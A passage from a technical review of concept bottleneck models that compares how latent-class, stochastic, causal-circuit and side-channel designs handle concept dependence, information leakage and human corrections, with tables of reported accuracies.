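Before the correction, 2% of samples contain an impossible pair. The correction multiplies 0.60 by 0.01 and 0.40 by 0.99, which gives 0.006 and 0.396. Dividing each by their sum gives the last column. The probability of a solid back falls from 0.60 to 0.025. This follows exactly from applying Bayes' rule to the distribution in the table, and updating the weights requires no sampling. A confident mistake therefore can't leave the model without usable samples, as it can in the autoregressive model.

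The same update can account for human mistakes. If an answer is wrong with probability ε, the model replaces p(cⱼ = 1 | k, x) in Lₖ with the probability that the person says "yes", which is (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p). With ε = 0.2, the answer "striped" raises the weight of the striped class to 72% instead of 98.5%, and later answers can still overturn it. Park flipped a fifth of all answers on the bird data. With this rule, the latent-class model averaged 93.7% label accuracy over the course of corrections, compared with 82.3% when it treated every answer as correct. None of the other models exceeded 84.0%.

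Mixtures, however, need many classes to represent many separate uncertainties. If five pairs of mutually exclusive concepts are uncertain independently of one another, a mixture needs 2⁵ = 32 classes to rule out every impossible combination, whereas a normal distribution needs only one covariance per pair.

### Label accuracy before any correction

Park compared the models with the same encoder on each dataset. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over runs.

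| Dataset | Plain hard | Stochastic, global | Stochastic, per input | Latent-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.3% (0.8) | 67.7% (0.3) | 69.9% (0.7) | 72.4% (0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.8% (0.3) | 70.1% (0.7) | 70.9% (0.3) | 71.5% (0.3) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.0% (0.5) | 39.8% (0.1) | 38.2% (0.6) | 40.0% (0.5) |
| Synthetic | 58.8% (5.6) | 58.1% (6.9) | 59.1% (5.8) | 59.2% (6.0) |

Only the bird result shows a large advantage for the latent-class model. On the synthetic data, the differences are much smaller than the spread. On CIFAR-100, the latent-class model's 0.2-point lead over the global stochastic model is also within the spread, and the per-input stochastic model barely improves on the plain hard one.

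The latent-class numbers come from a single-author preprint by Park, who also ran every baseline in the table. The reruns are mostly close to published results, but on CIFAR-10 Vandenhirtz and colleagues report 71.7% for their per-input model, slightly more than the latent-class model reaches.

There is better evidence that the per-input stochastic model outperforms the plain hard one. On birds, Park found a gain of 2.6 points, Vandenhirtz and colleagues 2.2, Hoffmann and colleagues 1.2, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) 1.7. The last three papers share several authors, so Park's is the only independent replication. The global version is less reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues measured it at 65.5%, 1.9 points below their plain hard model.

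The bird data also suit the latent-class model unusually well. Park initialises the latent classes by grouping the training images according to their concept labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. The search for the best settings allowed up to 200 classes, as many as there are species, so a class can roughly correspond to one species and its list of concepts. The likelihoods suggest that something like this happens. The latent-class model's average loss for a complete list of 112 concepts is 1.2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 30% for the whole correct list, compared with 9.2 nats for the per-input stochastic model and 16.6 for the plain hard one. The classes don't match species exactly, though, since one groups Brewer's blackbirds with crows, cowbirds and other black birds. Nobody has tested the model on the per-photograph bird labels, where this advantage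 should shrink.

### How much accuracy independent prediction had cost

One suspected cause of the accuracy gap between soft and hard models is that a plain hard model predicts its concepts independently. Park's soft model reaches 67.5% on birds and 69.6% on CIFAR-10, and both the per-input stochastic model and the latent-class model beat it on both datasets while passing on only binary values. The latent-class and global stochastic models also narrowly beat its 39.3% on CIFAR-100. In these comparisons, modelling dependence can therefore recover at least as much accuracy as is lost by using binary values.

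Hoffmann and colleagues ran the most direct test. They froze a trained hard model, including its label predictor, and added only a module that predicts the covariance. Label accuracy on birds rose from 67.4% to 68.4% with a global covariance and to 68.7% with a per-input one. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model. Switching the module off restores the original predictions, which could help where a regulator has already approved a model. They trained the module partly on the label loss, so some of the gain may come from fitting the label rather than from describing the concepts better.

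Continuous models also benefit from accounting for dependence between concepts, so using binary values can still reduce accuracy. Park added latent classes to a concept embedding model, which passes on vectors of numbers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.8% to 74.4%, almost three points above the binary latent-class model. On birds, it rose from 69.6% to 71.1%, slightly below the binary model. Some of the remaining advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from leakage.

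Modelling how the named concepts depend on each other can't make up for missing concepts. When Marcou and colleagues used only 9 of the 85 concepts in a dataset of animal photographs, the stochastic model scored 68.4% and the plain hard one 68.2%, while an ordinary network scored 92.5%. Their own model adds unnamed variables for this reason (see "When the concepts do not determine the label").

### What a few corrections achieve

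Dependence between concepts matters more once people start correcting them, because each correction also improves the predictions for related concepts. In Park's experiments, people corrected the most uncertain concept first. The first column gives label accuracy on birds after five corrections, and the others give the average over the course of corrections.

| Model | Birds, after five | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Synthetic |
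|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hard | 76.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% | 70.8% |
| Stochastic, per input | 87.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% | 74.8% |
| Latent-class | 96.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% | 76.9% |

The increase to 96.9% on birds is again partly due to the labels. Five yes/no answers can distinguish up to 32 candidates, which is more than enough if the model has narrowed the choice to a handful of species with known concept lists. On the synthetic data, the two-point lead over the stochastic model is smaller than the standard deviation over runs.

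The comparison also favours the latent-class model because Park trained its label predictor on true concepts as well as sampled ones, but didn't do so for the baselines in the table. In Park's CIFAR-10 runs without this extra loss, the stochastic model averaged 83.0% and the latent-class model 82.7%. With it, they averaged 84.0% and 84.5%. Using the extra loss for both models therefore removes two thirds of the latent-class model's lead in the table. Scarce concept labels can also reverse the ranking. With 70% of those labels in the training set deleted, the stochastic model was 1.7 points more accurate on birds before any correction.

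Early corrections sometimes make the stochastic model worse. On CIFAR-10, five corrections in random order took the per-input version from about 71% to 67.4%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also found that the first random corrections improved the concepts but not the label, which they attributed to the noisy concept labels from CLIP. Park attributes the problem to the oversized logit shift described above, which can move related concepts in the wrong direction.

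The evidence leans towards Park's explanation. The latent-class model's accuracy rose steadily even though it learned from the same noisy labels. Its extra training on true concepts may have helped, however. Marcou and colleagues also found that the stochastic model's concept predictions got slightly worse at first on the animal photographs, whose concept labels are fixed for each species rather than estimated by CLIP.

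Choosing a better order of corrections helps more here than using a better model. Park also tried asking first about the concept whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the label. With five corrections chosen this way, the same stochastic model reached 78.7% on CIFAR-10, 11 points more than with five random ones.

### Bias, size and speed

The stochastic model's training loss is too high on average, because it takes the logarithm of an average over a limited number of draws. Suppose that half of all logit draws give the annotated concepts a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The true probability is then 0.5, so the correct loss is 0.69 nats. With a single draw, the average loss is 1.20, and with 100 draws it is just under 0.70. The error shrinks when the draws differ less, which can push training towards a weaker covariance than the data support. Long concept lists should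 make this worse, since few draws come close to matching all the annotations. On birds, however, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that 10 draws were enough for the model to respond well to corrections.

The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of concepts, a limitation that Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge. The per-input version has to predict 6,328 numbers per image for 112 concepts and 398,278 for 892. Park measured the size of the concept layer for 900 concepts, and the time to process ten corrections on each of 512 images:

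| Model | Parameters | Time for 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hard | 231,000 | 1.7 ms |
| Stochastic, per input | 104 million | 1,189 ms |
| Latent-class, 10 classes | 243,000 | 2.8 ms |

Memory use is an obstacle for long concept lists. The delay matters less because it is about 2 milliseconds per image, too short for a person correcting one photograph to notice. The latent-class model also slows down with more classes, because it averages label predictions over ten samples per class. With 200 classes, it makes 2,000 predictions per image.

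### Exact sums over a causal graph

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) also keeps the concepts discrete but takes their dependencies from a causal graph that the builder supplies. Its concepts are attributes with several possible values, such as a digit from 0 to 9, so values of the same attribute exclude each other automatically. The label predictor is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities. The model marginalises without sampling by summing its predictions for every combination of attribute values, weighting each by the combination's probability.

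Until someone corrects an attribute, the model treats the attributes as independent given the image. After a correction, it combines two distributions over attribute combinations a:

q(a) ∝ p_image(a | x)^(1−α) · p_graph(a)^α.

The first comes from the image, with the corrected attribute fixed at its true value. The second comes from the causal graph after the same correction, without using the image. The weight α sets the balance between them.

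When a doctor confirms an effect, this rule changes the estimated probability of its cause, which a causal model should not do. Suppose the network gives a patient a 90% probability of being a smoker, 30% of all patients smoke, and a doctor confirms that the patient has bronchitis. The probability of smoking should stay at 90%, but it falls to 78% with α = 0.3 and to 37% with α = 0.9, because the rule pulls every uncorrected attribute towards its population average.

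That pull is useful when the image is misleading. On ordinary test data, the model performed about as well as the five others that Chen and Zhao tested, and was clearly better only at adding two handwritten digits. When they turned the images upside down and set α to 0.9, it beat the next best model by 23 percentage points on digit sums after one correction, and by 24 points on faces after two. The digit data have a strong dependence built in, since the second digit is one more than the first in 80% of examples, with 0 following 9. Someone who knows the first digit can therefore get the sum right 80% of the time without looking at the image.

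The method requires a known graph and a complete concept set, and in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The image datasets in these experiments have two and five attributes, so the results don't show whether the method would work with the 112 concepts in the bird data.

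## When the concepts do not determine the label

Better concept predictions can't help if the concept list leaves out something the label depends on. In the incomplete clothing dataset from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, there are ten equally common classes, but the concepts sort the photographs into only six types. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all "tops" and share one concept vector, so a label predictor that receives only this vector must assign all three the same label. Even with the true concepts, such a predictor can reach only 60% accuracy.

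The general condition for avoiding such a limit is

I(y; x | c) = 0,

which means that the input x gives no further information about the label y to someone who already knows the true concepts c. When the condition fails, no label predictor that receives only correct binary concepts can recover the missing information, however flexible it is. A hard model can exceed the limit only by leaking through its mistakes.

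A concept list that leaves the label uncertain is still complete if the input can't reduce that uncertainty.

### Two soft concepts that carry a third

Mahinpei and colleagues showed with synthetic data that a soft model can get around the limit. They drew three independent numbers for each example and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts indicate whether each number is positive, and the label is positive if at least two of the numbers are. They left the third concept out of the bottleneck.

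The two remaining concepts agree in half of the examples, which determines the label. In the other half they disagree, and the label equals the missing concept, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75%. Their AUC is 0.875, which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half.

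A jointly trained soft model with only these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Although the three concepts are independent, each of the model's two outputs also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5. The trained label predictor also made the first concept look more important than it is.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third unit without annotations, so that the model could represent the missing concept separately. Across runs, this unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it doesn't capture the concept consistently. The figure is hard to interpret because an unlabelled unit can represent "positive" with low values as easily as with high ones, so an AUC of 0.1 is as informative as 0.9. If 0.4 is the standard deviation, many runs must have had AUCs close to 0 or 1.

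More seriously, the extra unit sometimes carried information about the two named concepts as well. Even when all three concepts were annotated, each output also predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6. Adding a spare unit therefore doesn't stop soft concepts from leaking.

### A side channel beside hard concepts

Havasi and colleagues make the named concepts binary and then add a side channel of unnamed binary variables z. The label predictor receives both. Training maximises

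log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)], with z drawn from p(z | x).

The label predictor learns from the true concepts, so the label loss reaches the rest of the model only through the unnamed variables, z. REINFORCE estimates this gradient. Havasi and colleagues used 20 unnamed variables for the early warning task and 100 for bird classification, because adding more didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

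A user who wants a prediction based only on the named concepts can switch off the side channel. The label predictor still needs values for z, so a small network learns p(z | c), the distribution of z for a given set of concepts c. The model samples z from this distribution instead of using the image.

Suppose z encodes the missing concept in the three-number example. With the side channel on, the model can predict the label correctly even when the two named concepts disagree. With it off, z is equally likely to indicate either value of the missing concept, so the averaged prediction in those cases is 50%.

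Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is. Havasi and colleagues define the completeness score as

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. In the three-number example, the label carries 1 bit. The two named concepts supply all of it in half of the examples and none in the other half, so I(y; c) is 0.5 bits. If the input determines the label, I(y; c, x) is 1 bit and C is 0.5. Adding the third concept raises C to 1.

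In practice, the two quantities come from the model's log losses when it is given the true concepts, once with the side channel off and once with it on. In the example, these losses are 0.347 and 0 nats, and the label's entropy is 0.693, so C = (0.693 − 0.347) / 0.693 = 0.5. The estimate is reliable only if the side channel is well trained. If z has learned nothing, both losses are the same and C is 1, no matter how much the concept list leaves out.

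To test the side channel, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups. The hard model matched the label accuracy of a joint soft model with λ = 1 when the side channel was on, and performed like a hard model trained without one when it was off. They conclude that the side channel captures precisely the information that the soft model leaks. The matching accuracy is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't prove it, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

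Adding concept groups raised the completeness score to 1. On the bird data, the score reached 1 before the label accuracy from true concepts peaked. A true concept such as belly colour can help identify the species even when the photograph doesn't show the belly, but it then adds none of the photograph's information about the label.

Corrections still worked in these experiments, although Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the whole label and make them useless. On the early warning task, models trained on some of the concept groups responded to corrections exactly like the model trained on all of them. On birds, corrections helped less when training had included only one or two groups, but this gap closed quickly as the number of groups grew.

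### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because annotations are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. An accurate model must then use information that the listed concepts don't capture, so the goal should be to make leakage harmless rather than to eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga divides the bottleneck into the part C̄ᵢ that a correction to concept i changes, and a remainder R. Leakage is "benign" if two conditions hold.

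Sufficiency, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), means that the remainder contains all the information about the label that the named concepts lack.

Localisation, I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), means that the information about the label that concept i adds to the other concepts is in the part that a correction changes. If the remainder also held this information, correcting the concept would have little effect.

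To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, training adds a loss, L_int, the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int maximises sufficiency, provided that corrections leave the remainder unchanged and the label predictor is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation, but the argument is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where the correction supplies it is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

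The main experiment classifies bird species using 22 concepts from seven of the 28 concept groups. The leaky model is a hybrid that passes 22 soft concepts and 500 unnamed numbers to the label predictor. The last column shows how many of the five largest weights for each species are shared with an independently trained model.

| Model | Label accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top-five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
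| Independent, soft | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45 (two training runs compared) |
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without L_int | not listed | not listed | 2.01 |

The hybrid with L_int also responded better to corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected.

The baseline is an independently trained soft model. A hard baseline would probably have done about as well, since Marcou and colleagues report 47.9% for a hard model on a 22-concept version of the same data.

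The hybrid's 500 unnamed numbers are a side channel that corrections don't overwrite, so the result supports adding a side channel, not letting the concept values themselves leak. Corrections erase information that leaks through the concept values. On animal photographs with nine concepts, joint soft models trained with L_int started out more accurate than the independent model but at first lost accuracy as people corrected concepts. On the incomplete clothing data, the accuracy of the soft model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* fell from 91% to about 60%.

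The two positions are also more similar than they seem. Havasi and colleagues train their label predictor on the true concepts together with the side channel z, so their label loss is already computed with every concept corrected. This may be why the side channel didn't make corrections useless.

### What the usual measures can miss

Espinosa Zarlenga judges interpretability by concept accuracy, response to corrections and the label predictor's weights, and argues that critics of leakage rarely say what else they mean by interpretability. They could mean that a reader should be able to work out the prediction from the concepts. In a hard model without a side channel, the named concepts fully explain why the model predicted "shirt", even if they can't explain why the garment is a shirt and not a T-shirt. In the hybrid, two photographs with identical concept values can receive different labels,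 which the concepts can't explain.

Comparing the five largest weights may also understate the side channel's influence. The soft concepts lie between 0 and 1, while the unnamed numbers are unbounded, so a small weight on a large number can matter more than a large weight on a concept. Five hundred small contributions can also add up to a large one. Most of the hybrid's 26-point advantage presumably comes from these numbers, even though few of them receive the largest weights.

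A model can also make good use of corrections while its own concept values are unreliable, so a good response to corrections does not prove that its concepts are meaningful. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a black-box network with L_int but no concept loss, treating 22 of its units as concepts. The network responded to corrections, although the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 80.8%. This result also supports the claim that L_int encourages localisation.

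Another objection is that leakage can severely weaken the effect of corrections when inputs differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* for this claim and accepts that such safety concerns are legitimate. If fog changes a bird photograph, for example, the unnamed variables may take values that the label predictor never received in training. A person cannot correct these variables as they could correct a named concept like "yellow crown". In a hard model without a side channel, correcting every concept removes all of the photograph's influence on the label.

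### Corrections that make the prediction worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied directly to the defence of leakage with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that a correction can be arbitrarily harmful even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

The construction has one named concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one example, the label is C + 10U and the model gets C wrong 1% of the time. The side channel stores whether U differs from the predicted concept, rather than U itself, and the label predictor recovers U from this bit and the predicted concept.

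When the model gets C wrong, it still recovers U, so its answer is off by only 1. If a person then corrects C, the side channel stays the same, so comparing it with C gives the wrong U and the answer is off by 10. Correcting every mistake in C raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

Both the concept and the side channel are binary in this example, so hard concepts don't prevent the problem. The proof is evidence against the two conditions but not against L_int, which would penalise this solution because correcting the only concept is a full correction. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on the label predictor.

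L_int covers only the case where a person has corrected every concept. To examine partial correction, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction. With L_int, full correction lowered the average label loss slightly, by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction.

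An added loss, which penalises any increase in the label loss when one more concept is corrected, reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful however small the increase. But the figures are averages over many photographs, which can hide larger harm to individual ones. L_int also raised the mean squared error of the concepts from 0.141 to 0.156, and the additional loss brought it back to 0.146. Harm was more common when the concept set left more of the label unexplained, so a builder with a short concept list has the most reason to test partial corrections.

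### Updating the side channel after a correction

In the example with C and U, the correction did harm because the side channel stayed fixed. The residual stochastic model of Marcou and colleagues, also from October 2026, lets corrections change the side channel. It adds unnamed binary variables to the stochastic model and draws their logits from the same normal distribution as the concept logits. If an unnamed variable and a concept are correlated for a given image, correcting the concept also shifts that variable. Training includes L_int, which is computed after this update.

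| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Residual stochastic, without L_int | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Black box | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The residual models in the table have 20 unnamed variables. On birds, the full model exceeded 90% once people had corrected every concept, so it combined the named concepts with information they lack. With 500 unnamed variables and no L_int, corrections hardly changed its accuracy, but adding L_int made them effective again.

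Marcou and colleagues didn't test a version whose unnamed variables stay fixed during corrections. Their results therefore show that a binary side channel and L_int work well together, but not how much updating the unnamed variables contributes. They acknowledge that the effect of updating depends on the correlations the model learns, which may be weak.

The last row also helps interpret the 22-concept result of Espinosa Zarlenga. A classifier given the 22 true concepts identifies 84.9% of the birds, while the hard model, which uses predicted concepts, identifies 48%. Much of the hard model's error must therefore come from mispredicted concepts rather than missing ones, and a side channel can raise accuracy by bypassing those mistakes. The animal data provide clearer evidence of missing information, because the residual models are about 16 points more accurate than the classifier given the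 nine true concepts.

### How far a side channel displaces the concepts

The completeness score measures what information the concepts contain, not whether the model uses it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a linear label predictor that puts all its weight on one side-channel variable. If the concepts are complete, the score is still 1, even though correcting them would not change the predicted label.

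The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the side channel's value is replaced with one that does not depend on the input, either an average over the training data or a learned constant. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where they added two handwritten digits and the concepts identified both digits, which is enough to determine the sum.

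Penalising the difference between the two modes raised the score, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. For predicting whether a face looks young, the best linear model was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, the largest weights were mostly on named concepts such as grey hair.

Avoiding reliance on a side channel greatly reduces accuracy when the label predictor is too simple for the task. A linear label predictor can't compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so it needs a side channel even when no concepts are missing from the list. On the digit sums, linear models were accurate only when they depended entirely on the side channel. A more flexible label predictor solves this without adding concepts.

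The score needs a large test set and a baseline. Debot and Marra give a margin of ±2 percentage points for 1,000 test inputs, but their formula gives ±4.3. If 90% of inputs have the same label, a model that relies entirely on its side channel can still score 90%, because it predicts the common label whenever the channel is off.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a different measure. It divides the model's predictive power between the concepts and the side channel using Shapley values, a method for sharing credit between contributors. The paper randomly switches off the whole side channel during training to raise the concepts' share. Models with a higher concept share also gained more from corrections.

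On the incomplete clothing data, the side channel raised CREAM's accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%. The side channel has one variable per class, so a reviewer can check which classes depend on it. The variables for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots varied a lot between photographs, while those for trousers and dresses, which the concepts already identify, were almost constant.

A model can score perfectly on concept contribution because of how it is built. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and an unexplained remainder. Removing the remainder raised the measured contribution of concepts to 100% by definition. But the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, then levelled off at 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the developers kept the remainder.

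### Leaks inside soft values and side channels beside hard ones

Both designs give the label predictor information that the concepts lack, but they differ in how much control a reviewer has over it:

| | Leak inside soft values | Side channel beside hard concepts |
|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer can see | Ordinary-looking concept values, with the extra information mixed in | Separate variables, usually without a known meaning |
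| How to switch it off | Threshold the values, though the label predictor may depend on the soft ones | Draw the variables from the concepts alone, or fix them at an average |
| How to measure it | Estimate what the soft values add to the true concepts | Compare predictions with the channel on and off |
| What a correction does | Overwrites the leaked information in that concept | Leaves the channel unchanged, unless the model updates it |

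The right-hand column applies only if the named concepts don't leak. In a hybrid with soft concepts, a reviewer can switch off all 500 unnamed variables and still miss a leak in the 22 concept values. Debot and Marra avoid most of this problem by thresholding the concepts and keeping the label loss from changing them, although concept errors that differ between classes can still leak label information.

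A declared side channel may also carry most of the label information, so its presence alone doesn't show how much the label depends on the concepts. A reviewer can test this by running each case with the channel on and off. If the label stays the same, the named concepts are enough to produce it. If "shirt" changes to "T-shirt", the choice between them depended on information the named concepts don't describe.
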